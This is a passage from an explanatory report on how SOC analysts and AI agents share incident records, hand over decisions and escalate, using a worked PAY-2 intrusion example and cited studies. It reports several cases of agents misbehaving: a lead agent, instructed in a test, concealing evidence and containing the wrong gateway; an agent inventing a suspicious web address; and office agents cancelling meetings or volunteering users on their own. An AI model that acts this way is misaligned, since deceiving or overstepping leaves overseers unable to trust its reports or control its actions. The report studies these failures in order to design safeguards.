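People working together need common ground, meaning knowledge that they share and know they share. Suppose the agent reports that PAY-2 is "contained" after blocking its outgoing traffic. An analyst who takes "contained" to mean "isolated" may stop worrying about an intruder who can still reach other machines inside the network.

Analysts and agents also need to know what the others are doing. If an analyst restarts a server while the agent is copying its memory, the evidence is lost. They also need warning of planned actions, because an agent that disables an administrator account could lock out a colleague who is using it to investigate.

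People in the same room pick up much of this by listening. Maguire cites studies of space shuttle mission control, where staff coming on duty could catch up by following the voice channels, without burdening the controllers already handling the problem. An agent cannot overhear a phone call, so if an analyst learns by phone that an administrator is on holiday, the agent will keep treating that administrator's login as possibly legitimate until somebody enters the fact where the agent can read it.

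The agent in turn has to publish its current task, its next step and any assumption behind that step. This matters most after an interruption. If an analyst pauses the agent for ten minutes, the agent must reread the record before it resumes, because its earlier plan may depend on something that is no longer true.

### The fields of the record

| Field | What each entry contains | Who updates it |
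|---|---|---|
| Confirmed facts | What happened, when and on which machine, with the saved result and the query that produced it | Agent or analyst; the software rejects an entry without evidence |
| Hypotheses | Each open explanation with the evidence for and against it, and each rejected one with the reason | Agent or analyst |
| Confidence | The probability of each open hypothesis, who estimated it and when | Agent and analyst, separately |
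| Affected assets | Each machine or account, marked suspected, confirmed, cleared or not checked | Agent or analyst |
| Actions | The target, the state (proposed, running, completed or failed), the observed effect and the expiry time | The software that runs the tools |
| Open questions | What nobody knows yet, who is finding out and when to expect an answer | Agent or analyst |
| Decisions | Each pending decision, who holds it and the deadline | The software, following the team's rules for passing decisions |
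| Next steps | What each participant will do next | Each participant |

Rejected hypotheses stay in the record so that nobody tests them again and the team can reopen one if the evidence against it turns out to be wrong. Servers that nobody has examined get the status "not checked", because a reader could otherwise assume that a server missing from the list is safe.

The actions field needs information from every system that can carry out containment. At the University of South Florida's SOC, Banstola and colleagues found two tickets on which the agent recommended a step that had already been taken, such as disabling a user's account or dropping traffic at the firewall. A redundant recommendation wastes little time, but an agent with no record that Defender has isolated a machine could misread the machine's inactivity as a sign that the intruder has left.

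Recording the analyst's and the agent's confidence separately preserves any disagreement between them. At the university, analysts often deleted the agent's stated uncertainty when they closed an alert as harmless. That makes sense for a finished ticket, but during an incident the agent's doubt might prompt a colleague to check again. The analyst should therefore add a second estimate and leave the agent's in place.

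In a later version of their framework, Wang and Lu call such a record a "process" and distinguish it from a plan or an execution log because it is persistent, explicit and editable. They divide it into five modules. The problem space covers goals and assumptions, which in incident response are the hypotheses and open questions. The workflow organises the work and includes decisions and next steps. Operations are the actions, the environment holds shared material such as evidence and assets, and reflection covers the reasons for changing course. A team can use the framework to check its record for missing fields, but the framework is conceptual and aimed at open-ended office work, so it is not evidence that a record speeds up containment.

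Two people, or a person and an agent, may update the record at the same time. To prevent actions based on old information, the software can number each version and require the agent to cite the version it read when it requests a containment action. If someone has since changed an entry that the action depends on, the software refuses the request and the agent has to read the new version.

The record should link to any text written by the attacker, mark it as untrusted and state only what the team has established about it. A forged log entry that misleads one agent does limited harm, but if it were copied into the confirmed facts, it would mislead everyone who reads the record.

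### PAY-2 fourteen minutes into an incident

Suppose an alert about PAY-2 arrives at 2:10 a.m. The on-call analyst is called Osei, the duty manager is Hale, and Lewis is an administrator whose account, adm-lewis, has signed in to the server. At 2:24 the record looks like this:

| Field | Version 23, 02:24 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed facts | 02:08: adm-lewis signed in to PAY-2 from an address Lewis had not used before (login log). 02:11: PAY-2 started a program missing from the software inventory (endpoint log). 02:13: PAY-2 contacted an outside address for the first time in 90 days (firewall log). |
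| Open hypotheses | H1: an intruder is using Lewis's password. H2: Lewis is making an unplanned repair while travelling. |
| Rejected hypothesis | H3: the nightly backup caused the traffic. The agent rejected this at 02:15 because the backup ended at 01:40 and uses another account (job log). |
| Confidence | Agent at 02:20: H1 60%, H2 35%, something else 5%. Osei: no estimate yet. |
| Affected assets | PAY-2: suspected. adm-lewis: suspected. PAY-1, the other payment server: not checked. |
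| Action completed | Block PAY-2's outgoing traffic except to the bank. The firewall accepted the rule at 02:16, but an open connection survived until the agent ended it at 02:19. No other outgoing traffic since. The block expires at 06:16. |
| Action running | Search for adm-lewis on all other servers, due at 02:27. |
| Actions proposed | Isolate PAY-2. Disable adm-lewis. |
| Open questions | Is Lewis working on PAY-2? Osei phoned at 02:21, got no answer and is trying Lewis's manager. Did data leave before the block? The agent is adding up the traffic, due at 02:28. |
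| Decisions | Isolate PAY-2 and disable adm-lewis: Osei, by 02:31. Renew or lift the block: Hale, by 06:16. |
| Next steps | Agent: finish both searches, revise H1, and contain nothing else without Osei. Osei: reach Lewis. |

A network engineer who joins now can see within about a minute that the backup is not the cause, PAY-1 still needs checking and somebody is already phoning Lewis.

The record also shows Osei how best to use the remaining seven minutes. After the block, isolating the server costs another £280,000 and would prevent £500,000 of loss if an intruder is present. At a 60% chance of an intruder, isolation saves only £20,000 on average. Suppose Lewis's manager can settle the question within five minutes. Waiting for the answer removes a 40% chance of spending £280,000 for nothing, which is worth £112,000. By the earlier estimate, an intruder would do 5% of the remaining damage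 in that time, which costs £15,000 on average. Phoning the manager first is therefore worth far more than isolating the server immediately. Osei could easily miss this in a chat channel, where the question about Lewis might be forty messages back.

The 60% is still only the agent's untested estimate, but putting the evidence beside the number lets Osei disagree with it.

### What the South Florida field studies found

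Nobody appears to have tested a complete record of this kind in a working SOC. The university study comes closest, because analysts there decided how much of an agent's investigation to adopt as their own. The two researchers built the agent during their 14 months as analysts, designing it to fit the work they were doing. It presented its evidence the way analysts would in their own reports, and other analysts could use it on live tickets for the last four months.

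At first, analysts hardly used the agent, putting only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. It reported its lookups as text, and although the text was correct, one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. The researchers then had the software that runs the tools capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, as analysts did for their own reports. Over the following two months, analysts brought the agent 105 more tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of them. In the last four weeks that Banstola and colleagues measured, the agent handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

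The screenshots worked as evidence because the language model produced only text, so an image of a reputation service's page had to come from the page itself. This is a good reason to require a saved result for every confirmed fact. On one ticket, the agent made up a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and the analyst only found out by asking where it had come from.

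The facts field needs the query and the machine as well as the result, because a genuine result can still be misleading. One analyst complained that a screenshot showed no Defender results only because the agent had searched a single type of log. On another ticket, the alert linked to a malware sample as background reading, and the agent reported the sample as though it were on the user's machine.

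Besides the 91% reuse rate given earlier, Banstola and colleagues scored how much of each draft survived by comparing its words with those of the final report. The median was 96.7%, but the tickets fell largely into two groups, with 59 scoring at least 95% and 28 scoring below 75%. Even a report written from scratch about the same incident scored around 50%, so many of the low scores came from drafts that analysts mostly replaced. Analysts tended to keep nearly all of a draft or write their own. Recording facts and conclusions as separate entries would make it easier for analysts to accept a fact while rejecting the conclusion drawn from it.

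Analysts also seldom corrected the agent. On 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no message after the opening request. On 12 tickets, the agent's tools failed to identify a device, user or payload, and the analyst added the missing details to the final report by hand. Those tickets were then finished, so the agent no longer needed the details. In a live incident, the agent would continue without them and might contain the wrong machine. A correction therefore has to go in a single entry that both the agent and colleagues read.

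Analysts could write their own instructions for the agent, which also set the layout of its reports. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 tickets that ran under an analyst's instructions and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original ones. It was 94.2% on 15 tickets that used a version in which the researchers had changed only the layout. The analysts who wrote their own instructions may have liked the agent more, so editing did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, these results are a reason to let each analyst choose how the record looks. Wang and Lu recommend separating the display from the underlying process, so that one person can see a timeline and another a list while both read the same entries.

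Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate without it | Own estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes; up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine; 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

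The measured times include interruptions, so they are longer than the work itself took. But nobody timed the same analysts without the agent, and A5's median time is longer than A5's own estimate for a routine ticket. The time saving is plausible for A2 and A3 and uncertain for A5.

The study covered one university, where most of the analysts were students. Managers offered the agent only to the more experienced analysts, who could choose whether to use it. The researchers had built the agent they were evaluating. Most importantly, the agent could not contain threats. Closing harmless tickets faster frees analysts for other work, but it does not show that a team with an agent would stop an intruder sooner.

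*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how another group with members from the same university tried a similar method for six months in a multinational's SOC, where everyone worked remotely. Two researchers learned the job through video meetings and shared screens, then worked with staff to build tools for finding the root cause of an incident, locating assets and writing log queries. They began with the company's playbooks and a vendor's sample queries, and analysts later contributed real examples. Staff who had been sceptical kept using the tools. The study is better evidence for how to win analysts over than for how much time the tools saved, and it suggests that a team should design its record's fields with the people who will fill them in.

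### Why a written summary cannot replace the record

A team could have a language model summarise the chat every few minutes instead of filling in the fields. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested summaries written at the end of an investigation, using 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. When the models worked alone, 35% of their summaries omitted critical details and 42% contained factual errors. Some summaries may have had both faults, so between 42% and 77% had at least one.

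When analysts wrote the summaries with models, they needed less effort, and the summaries were easier to read and more consistent. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in the study. But a finished investigation is easier to summarise than an incident in progress, where the next decision may depend on a detail the summary omits.

Executives and lawyers will still want prose summaries. The model can write these from the record's entries and link each sentence to an entry so that readers can check important claims. When a sentence and its entry are both wrong, the analyst corrects both so that the error doesn't return in the next summary.

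### Mixed teams that performed better and felt less connected

Analysts' opinions of an agent don't reliably show whether the collaboration works. In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people online to play a game in which teams of three send police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies. Some events needed several crews, often in a set order. The researchers compared ten teams of each kind: three people; two people and one AI agent; one person and two agents; and three agents.

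Both kinds of mixed team scored higher than the all-human teams, and the all-agent teams scored highest. But people in the mixed teams reported much weaker shared understanding. On a scale from 0 to 100, all-human teams averaged about 75, teams with one agent about 44, and teams with two agents 43. McNeese and colleagues describe the drop as 58%, but these scores give a drop of about 42%.

The agents had practised the game 200,000 times, whereas the people had read a training page and watched short videos, so the higher scores mostly reflect skill. The agents also could not chat, so they would do badly on the survey questions about whether teammates listened well or tried to express their opinions, however well they coordinated.

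The players did share a display with a card for each emergency. The card listed the crews needed and showed which had arrived, so a player could see without asking anyone that an emergency still lacked a fire engine. The agents received the state of the game as numbers. Sharing this information probably helped people and silent agents coordinate, but the experiment did not compare teams with and without the cards.

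In a SOC, unlike in the game, nobody has a correct list of what each incident needs. Analysts who feel out of touch with the agent may be slow to notice when it is wrong. This problem would rarely show up in a predictable game with a well-trained agent. A team should therefore measure analysts' understanding directly, for example by pausing a practice incident, asking each analyst which machines are contained and what the agent will do next, and comparing the answers with the record.

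### The wrong gateway

A record can also preserve an error that somebody has already noticed. In the simulated incident mentioned earlier from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a lead agent contained the wrong one of two remote-access gateways. The agents could not see one another's files and communicated only by message.

The analyst agent had a process tree, a diagram of which program started which. It traced a beacon, malware's regular contact with its operator, to the gateway vpn-gw-2. The agent asked which gateway the lead had contained, and the lead named vpn-gw-1. The agent said this conflicted with its evidence because the only activity it could find on vpn-gw-1 was a harmless certificate renewal. It asked the lead to contain vpn-gw-2 instead. The lead refused and told the agent to note the conflict in its own record.

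The analyst agent did so in its narrative and added that nobody had confirmed the containment, but it left vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained host. The run still scored 0.71 out of 1, even though the response left the compromised gateway connected.

The lead was deliberately covering up what happened. In this group of tests, one agent is privately instructed to do so while another holds the evidence, so the case does not show how often cooperative agents would behave this way. But in a real incident, a lead that had misread a log or read planted text could be just as hard for the other agent to persuade.

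Part of the problem was that "contained host" could mean either the machine that somebody had cut off or the machine that needed containing. The entry, vpn-gw-1, was right only in the first sense. A reader who checked only that field would conclude that the team had dealt with the intruder.

Separate records can also hide a disagreement. In another incident from the same study, a commander agent blamed a degraded content-delivery service, while a forensics agent blamed someone misusing an access token from outside the network. The commander had withheld the log entry that would have resolved the disagreement. Both agents' records passed the format checks, and nothing required the two accounts to agree.

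### Safeguards for the target, objections and effects

The gateway case suggests three changes to the actions field. The first is to record a single authoritative target for each containment action. The entry names the machine by its asset number and links to evidence about that machine, and the isolation tool takes its target from the entry instead of from a message. In the gateway case, the lead would have had to attach evidence about vpn-gw-1, and the only item available was the certificate renewal. A dishonest lead could still attach it, but anyone reading the entry could see that it proved little.

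The shared record should also show objections beside the action they concern. The analyst agent raised its objection only with the lead, which had a strong incentive to ignore it, and then in the narrative of its own report. In the shared record, an objection would mark the action as disputed and go to a person who did not choose the target. It would stay visible until that person accepted or rejected it and gave a reason.

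An objection should not automatically release a machine or stop the whole response, because an agent misled by planted text could stop the team from acting by objecting to everything. While a person decides, vpn-gw-1 can stay isolated, and the agents can take any smaller step on vpn-gw-2 that their authority allows. The dispute needs a deadline because the intruder may still be active.

Finally, the team must confirm that each action took effect. A tool's "success" reply may mean only that the security console accepted the request. On PAY-2, the firewall accepted the new rule at 2:16, but an existing connection stayed open for another three minutes. The record should mark an action as completed only after a separate source, such as the network's traffic log, shows the expected change.

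That check must cover the attack as well as the target. A test of vpn-gw-1 would have found it successfully isolated even if the malware on vpn-gw-2 was still running and sending its beacon. Before isolating a machine, the agent should therefore record what it expects to stop and by when. If the beacon is still active five minutes later, the software reopens the incident and alerts an analyst, even if every agent agrees that the containment succeeded.

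## Handing a decision from agent to analyst and back

In the PAY-2 incident, the on-call analyst, Osei, has until 2:31 a.m. to decide whether to isolate the server. If Osei doesn't answer, the agent could keep waiting while an intruder works, or it could make a decision the firm did not want it to make alone. Researchers who built office assistants in 2000 tried both approaches, and both failed.

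### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each agent acted for one person, rescheduling meetings, ordering lunch and volunteering its user to give talks. Almost a dozen ran continuously from June to December 2000, according to the team's retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008). The researchers had set out to study how agents coordinate with one another and had not expected that how to divide decisions between agent and user would become a research problem.

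*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a problem with agents that learned from their users' past choices which decisions to make alone and which to pass to the user. After passing on a decision, an agent waited indefinitely for an answer. If its user was out of reach, colleagues waited in the meeting room and heard nothing.

The researchers then had the agent decide if its user did not reply within five minutes. This generally worked better, but one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give. A third followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

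An agent asks the user for a decision because it expects the user to decide better. If the user doesn't reply within five minutes, the decision returns to the agent, which usually knows no more than when it asked and so is still less able to decide well.

### Planned transfers and steps that buy time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance. Some steps pass the decision to a person or an agent, often for a limited time. Others reduce the harm caused by waiting, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. An agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting, ask again, and only then decide for itself.

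To compare strategies, the researchers calculate each one's expected utility (EU), its average value over everything that might happen. For a strategy with no time-buying step, they need three quantities:

- *EQ*, decision quality, is the average value of the decision a particular party would make, allowing for the chance and cost of mistakes. EQ_H is the human's and EQ_A is the agent's.
- *P*(*t*), response probability, describes how likely the human is to answer at each time *t*.
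- *W*(*t*), waiting cost, is the harm that results from leaving the decision unmade until time *t*.

For the strategy "ask the human for time *T*, then act", the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (EQ_H(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (EQ_A(T) − W(T)),

where S(T) is the probability that the human has not answered by *T*. The integral covers answers that arrive in time, each worth the human's decision less the cost of the wait. The last term covers silence, after which the agent decides and the team has paid for the whole wait. Setting *T* to zero means acting at once, and an infinite *T* means waiting however long the answer takes.

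The penalty for waiting rose steeply for the Elves, because a delay is much more disruptive once people have gathered in a room. For a small meeting with the user at their desk, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 if the agent decided at once, 41.9 if it asked the user and later took the decision back, and −277 if it waited indefinitely. If the meeting was large and the user was away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once.

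The new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the serious errors. Their remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. Users could also forbid actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the agents planned around the restriction. A SOC agent would have to treat its permission matrix the same way. However, the researchers did not run the old and new agents side by side, and nobody in the office was trying to exploit a delay.

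### When a time limit pays

Waiting may be less dramatic in a SOC. Suppose it costs a steady *w* per minute, and the analyst is equally likely to answer in any minute that passes, at a rate of *λ* per minute. The average response time is then 1/*λ*. The probability of no answer by time *T* is e^(−λT), and the average wait, cut short at *T*, is (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. If decision quality does not change with time, the equation becomes

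EU = (1 − e^(−λT)) × EQ_H + e^(−λT) × EQ_A − w × (1 − e^(−λT))/λ,

which simplifies to

EU = EQ_A + (1 − e^(−λT)) × (EQ_H − EQ_A − w/λ).

The final bracket is the improvement the analyst would make to the decision, minus the average cost of waiting for an answer with no time limit. The factor in front of it rises from 0 towards 1 as *T* grows. If the bracket is positive, a longer limit is always better, so the agent should wait as long as it takes. If it is negative, any wait loses money, so the agent should act at once. A time limit gives a result between those of acting at once and waiting indefinitely, so it never beats both. Scerri and colleagues also concluded that, under these conditions, an agent with good reason to ask should leave the decision with the human.

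This result depends on nothing changing during the wait. Waiting another minute is worthwhile if the chance of an answer in that minute, multiplied by how much the answer would improve the decision, exceeds the harm from the delay. A time limit is useful when waiting is worthwhile at first but later stops being so. Delay may become more harmful, for example because the intruder starts encrypting files. The lack of a reply may also be a sign that nobody is there, which makes an answer in the next minute less likely than it seemed at the start.

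### Isolating PAY-2, asking, or blocking first

Suppose that at 2:15 a.m., before any block is in place, the agent puts the probability that PAY-2 is compromised at 40%. As before, the avoidable loss is 1,500 and the disruption cost is 300, in thousands of pounds. Relative to doing nothing, isolating the server at once is worth 0.4 × 1,500 − 300 = 300. An analyst who always judges correctly would isolate it only if it was compromised, so the analyst's decision is worth 0.4 × (1,500 − 300) = 480, also relative to doing nothing.

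The analyst takes 20 minutes on average to answer. Suppose an intruder can do half of the avoidable damage in that time, rather than in the 40 minutes assumed earlier. The damage is then 37.5 a minute if there is an intruder, or an expected 15 a minute given a 40% probability of one. Asking the analyst is worth 480 − 20 × 15 = 180, compared with 300 for isolating at once.

The agent could gain time by first blocking the remote logins that administrators use to manage PAY-2. Customers' payments would continue, and the firm can leave the responders' channel open. Suppose blocking costs 20 and reduces the waiting cost from 15 to 3 a minute. Blocking and then asking is worth 480 − 20 − 20 × 3 = 400, the best of the three choices.

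PAY-2's row in the matrix lets the agent block outgoing traffic, but not administrative connections. If the outgoing block, which also costs 20, cut the damage per minute by two-thirds, blocking and then asking would be worth 360. Adding the administrative block to the row would therefore gain the firm another 40 in a case like this.

The ranking depends on the analyst, so the table varies the analyst's average response time and accuracy. An analyst who is 90% accurate is wrong in one in ten cases with an intruder and one in ten cases without.

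| Analyst | Isolate at once | Ask | Block administrative connections, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in 5 minutes, always right | 300 | 405 | **445** |
| Answers in 20 minutes, always right | 300 | 180 | **400** |
| Answers in 60 minutes, always right | **300** | 0, because the damage is already done | 280 |
| Answers in 5 minutes, 80% accurate | 300 | 273 | **313** |
| Answers in 20 minutes, 90% accurate | 300 | 114 | **334** |
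| Answers in 20 minutes, 80% accurate | **300** | 48 | 268 |

If the analyst is always right, blocking first and then asking is the best choice when the average response time is between about 2 and 53 minutes. The block is unnecessary if the analyst responds faster, and if the analyst responds more slowly, the remaining damage outweighs the benefit of a better decision. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern for postponing meetings, which helped most when the user was neither very likely nor very unlikely to reply. With an average response time of 20 minutes, the analyst must be right about 85% of the time for blocking and asking to be better than immediate isolation.

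With a perfect analyst who takes 20 minutes, isolating at once becomes the best choice when the probability of compromise exceeds about 62%. The matrix still reserves that step for a person, but when the agent can block first, waiting for a person costs the firm only 20 or 32 in the two rows of the table where immediate isolation is the best choice.

Assuming that harm grows linearly with waiting time overstates the harm of very long waits, because an intruder can do at most 1,500 of damage. If response times vary as the formula assumes, capping the damage at that amount raises the value of asking without a block from 180 to about 240, which is still below 300.

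Compromising with a 15-minute limit on waiting can be a poor choice here. If the agent asked the analyst without applying the administrative block and isolated the server after 15 minutes of silence, the strategy would be worth 237, less than isolating immediately. With the block in place, the same limit would be worth 343, less than the 400 from waiting for the analyst.

Now suppose the intruder finds a way around the block after 30 minutes and the loss from waiting returns to 15 a minute. The analyst has a one in 20 chance of answering in any minute, and the analyst's decision is worth 180 more than the agent's, so waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the loss is below 9. The agent should therefore stop waiting when the loss rises to 15. A 30-minute limit would be worth 373, compared with 346 for waiting indefinitely and 300 for isolating at once.

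Doubt about whether the analyst can be reached has a similar effect. If the block holds, the best limit is about 42 minutes when there is a one in five chance that the analyst's phone is off, and about 14 minutes when the chance is one in two. These limits assume that the agent decides next, but a team with a second analyst can call that person much sooner.

The manufacturing firm can work out a strategy for each class of asset in advance, so nobody needs to solve these equations during an incident. For PAY-2 the strategy would be "block, then ask", and for the finance laptop FIN-23 it would be "isolate, then tell an analyst". Scerri and colleagues similarly replaced their planning software for one type of decision with three lines of code, because the costs and response times hardly varied, and the timing of the decisions differed by only a few hours over several days.

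### When to hand over and whom to call

An agent may not recognise that it needs help. João Aires of Mercedes-Benz.io, a software company within the carmaker's group, gives an example from IT failures. As Aires, in *Shift-AI*, recounts, an agent investigated one service while the fault lay in another that the first had recently come to depend on. The agent had no record of this connection, and its explanation looked plausible. A team should therefore base handovers on events that software or a colleague can detect, as well as on the agent's stated doubts:

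- The next useful action is outside the agent's authority, or the agent has reached a limit, such as ten isolated laptops.
- The agent's estimate is close enough to the threshold that one more fact could change the action.
- Several searches in a row have produced nothing that changes the estimate.
- A containment action has reported success, but its expected effect has not appeared.
- A colleague or another agent disputes the target.
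- Text that the attacker could have written gives instructions to the agent.

The agent should ask as soon as it sees that it will need an answer, and keep working in the meantime. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analysed agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. An agent in their model can search for a missing fact, ask the person, or do work that does not depend on the answer. Asking sooner can be better when the agent has other work, because the person may reply while the agent is busy. The agent can also keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. On PAY-2, this means phoning Osei at once, while the agent searches the other servers, instead of after the search.

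When several agents are waiting for the same analyst, the best order depends on the whole queue. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer to an urgent question by itself. If the only other question is less urgent and a search probably won't answer it, the person should take the urgent one first. Adding a third question that only the person can answer reverses the order, because the agent with the urgent question can search while the person starts on the others. In simulations where the person always answered correctly, the researchers' method for ordering questions reduced costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. A SOC might still prefer to sort its queue by severity, because a tired analyst can follow that rule, but it should let agents withdraw questions they no longer need answered.

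The person at the top of the call list must be able to make the decision as well as answer the phone. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that escalation fails if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to act on it. A junior analyst who answers in one minute but has no permission to isolate PAY-2 only adds a step. For the payment server, the firm could use this list:

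| Time without acceptance | Person to call | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Osei, the on-call analyst | Isolate PAY-2 |
| 3 minutes | A second analyst, through a different phone or messaging system | Isolate PAY-2 |
| 8 minutes | Hale, the duty manager | Isolate PAY-2, or renew or lift the block |

Calling both analysts at once would be faster. If each takes 20 minutes on average to respond and their response times are independent, the first answer arrives after 10 minutes on average. That raises the value of blocking administrative connections and asking from £400,000 to £430,000, so the second call is worth £30,000. Waking two people for every laptop would soon exhaust them, but the firm can do it for PAY-2. The calls should go through different systems because a single network fault could otherwise block both.

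The list ends with a person, unlike the Elves' five-minute rule. If nobody has decided by 2:31, the block stays in place, the server remains connected to the bank, and the software keeps calling. A firm that wanted the agent to isolate PAY-2 then would have to write that into the matrix beforehand.

### What the handover message contains

An analyst who wakes at 2:16 a.m. has little time to read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists the minimum contents of an agent's handover: the original task word for word, the progress so far including failed attempts, the reason for escalating, the saved state needed to resume, and suggested next steps labelled as suggestions. A containment decision also needs a deadline and a statement of what will happen if nobody answers. The message to Osei could read:

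| Part | Message at 02:16 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Isolate PAY-2 or leave it connected, by 02:31. Without an answer, the block stays and Hale decides. |
| Severity | 40% chance that an intruder controls a payment server. Isolation costs about £300,000. |
| Situation | The account adm-lewis signed in from a new address. PAY-2 then started an unknown program and contacted an unknown outside address. |
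| Done so far | Requested a block on outgoing traffic except to the bank; effect not yet confirmed. Ruled out the nightly backup. |
| Reason for asking | The agent has no authority to isolate PAY-2. |
| Fact that would help most | Whether Lewis is working on the server now. |
| Suggestion | Phone Lewis before deciding. |
| Agent's next step | Search the other servers for adm-lewis. Contain nothing else. |

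The message should link to the shared progress record rather than copy it, because a copy soon goes out of date. For *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) interviewed six people who hand over work between shifts in cyber incident response teams. One said a note written at 9 a.m. might be wrong by 9:30. Another said someone joining after three days and nights would have to read six handovers to understand the incident. Teams also sometimes passed on tasks that the next analysts weren't permitted to do.

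Kent and colleagues showed six participants a checklist and a fuller template, and five preferred the template. The template covers actions taken, containment still pending and the reasons for decisions, and ends with an acknowledgement from the incoming team and signatures from both team leads. Participants liked having room to explain their reasoning but also wanted something quick to fill in. An agent can reduce the work by drafting most of the fields, but somebody still has to check them. Six interviews can show what people find useful, but they cannot establish whether the template prevents errors.

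### Evidence from hospitals and control rooms

Medicine has better data on handoffs. When doctors hand over patients at the end of a shift, hospitals use a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the format in nine hospitals, together with training and observation of the doctors. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. The Hospitalist (2015) adds that handoffs took no longer, but cautions that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish what caused the change.

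Better handovers do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 electronic handovers in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022). Eight of nine quality measures had improved after 18 months, but readmission rates did not change significantly. Readmissions have many causes besides poor handovers, and a study of this size might miss a small effect.

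Getting people to keep using the format is also hard, but software seems to help. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A SOC can also have the software block any handover that lacks a deadline or a named decision.

The medical results are a good reason to use a fixed format for handovers and have the receiver restate the information. They do not show how many false containments a SOC would avoid, because doctors hand over to other doctors, and an illness does not change its behaviour to evade them as an attacker can.

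Handover practices also come from control rooms, although without comparable measurements. Kent and colleagues list 21 strategies that other researchers observed at NASA's Johnson Space Center, two Canadian nuclear power plants, and dispatch centres for trains and ambulances. Staff read information back to confirm it, made clear who was responsible for each duty, and limited new actions during the update. They also delayed the transfer if they worried that the process was unstable. In a SOC, an analyst whose shift ends while a team is isolating a group of servers should stay until the team has confirmed the result.

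### Accepting the decision

The agent must keep calling people on the list until Osei accepts the decision, because sending a message does not transfer it. Scerri and colleagues noted that an agent that emails its user may not know whether the user has read the message. Even a read receipt is not enough, because someone can open a message and fall asleep again.

Suppose Osei accepts at 2:18 and replies, "I'm deciding whether to isolate PAY-2 by 2:31. I'll phone Lewis. The agent will contain nothing else." If Osei wrongly believed that the server was already isolated, the reply would probably reveal it. Once Osei replies, the software records that Osei holds the decision and stops calling the second analyst. If two people answer at the same moment, the first to accept holds the decision and the other can see who that is.

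The original deadline still applies. Osei could accept and then lose the connection, so at 2:31 the decision passes to Hale unless Osei has made it or recorded a reason for needing longer. Hale also has to accept, and the software rejects a late instruction from Osei unless Hale hands the decision back. Otherwise Hale could decide to keep PAY-2 connected while Osei, back online, isolates it.

Analysts can also take control without the agent asking. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which a person pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the person starts operating the system or carrying out the agent's steps directly. Either way, the software needs a rule for work already in progress. A log search can stop at once, but a copy of a server's memory should usually finish because a partial copy may be useless.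 If the agent has already sent a request to isolate a machine, stopping the agent may not stop the request, so the analyst needs to see whether the machine is still connected before doing anything else.

### Handing work back to the agent

Suppose Lewis's manager tells Osei at 2:27 that Lewis is asleep at home and has not touched the server. Osei isolates PAY-2 at 2:28 and disables adm-lewis a minute later. Osei then wants the agent to check the other payment server, PAY-1, and hands back only that task.

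The agent's earlier plan may have included watching PAY-2 for another sign-in by adm-lewis. No sign-in can succeed now, and an agent that did not know why might conclude that the intruder had given up. Before resuming, it should work through these steps:

1. Read every change to the record since the version it last used, including who made each change and why.
2. Check the current state of the affected machines and accounts, because an analyst may have acted without updating the record yet.
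3. Cancel its waiting requests and treat earlier approvals as expired.
4. State its new task, the limits on it and its first step, and wait for Osei to confirm them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving an agent's state, which lets the agent resume without starting over. The agent can safely reuse the results of completed searches, provided each result keeps its time and source, but it should rework its planned actions from the current record.

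When handing work back to the agent, the analyst must also name the task precisely. "Carry on" could mean checking PAY-1 or resuming responsibility for the whole incident. If Osei keeps the decision about disconnecting PAY-1, the agent can report a suspicious program there but cannot assume that its permission to isolate PAY-2 also covers PAY-1.

### Working at the same time

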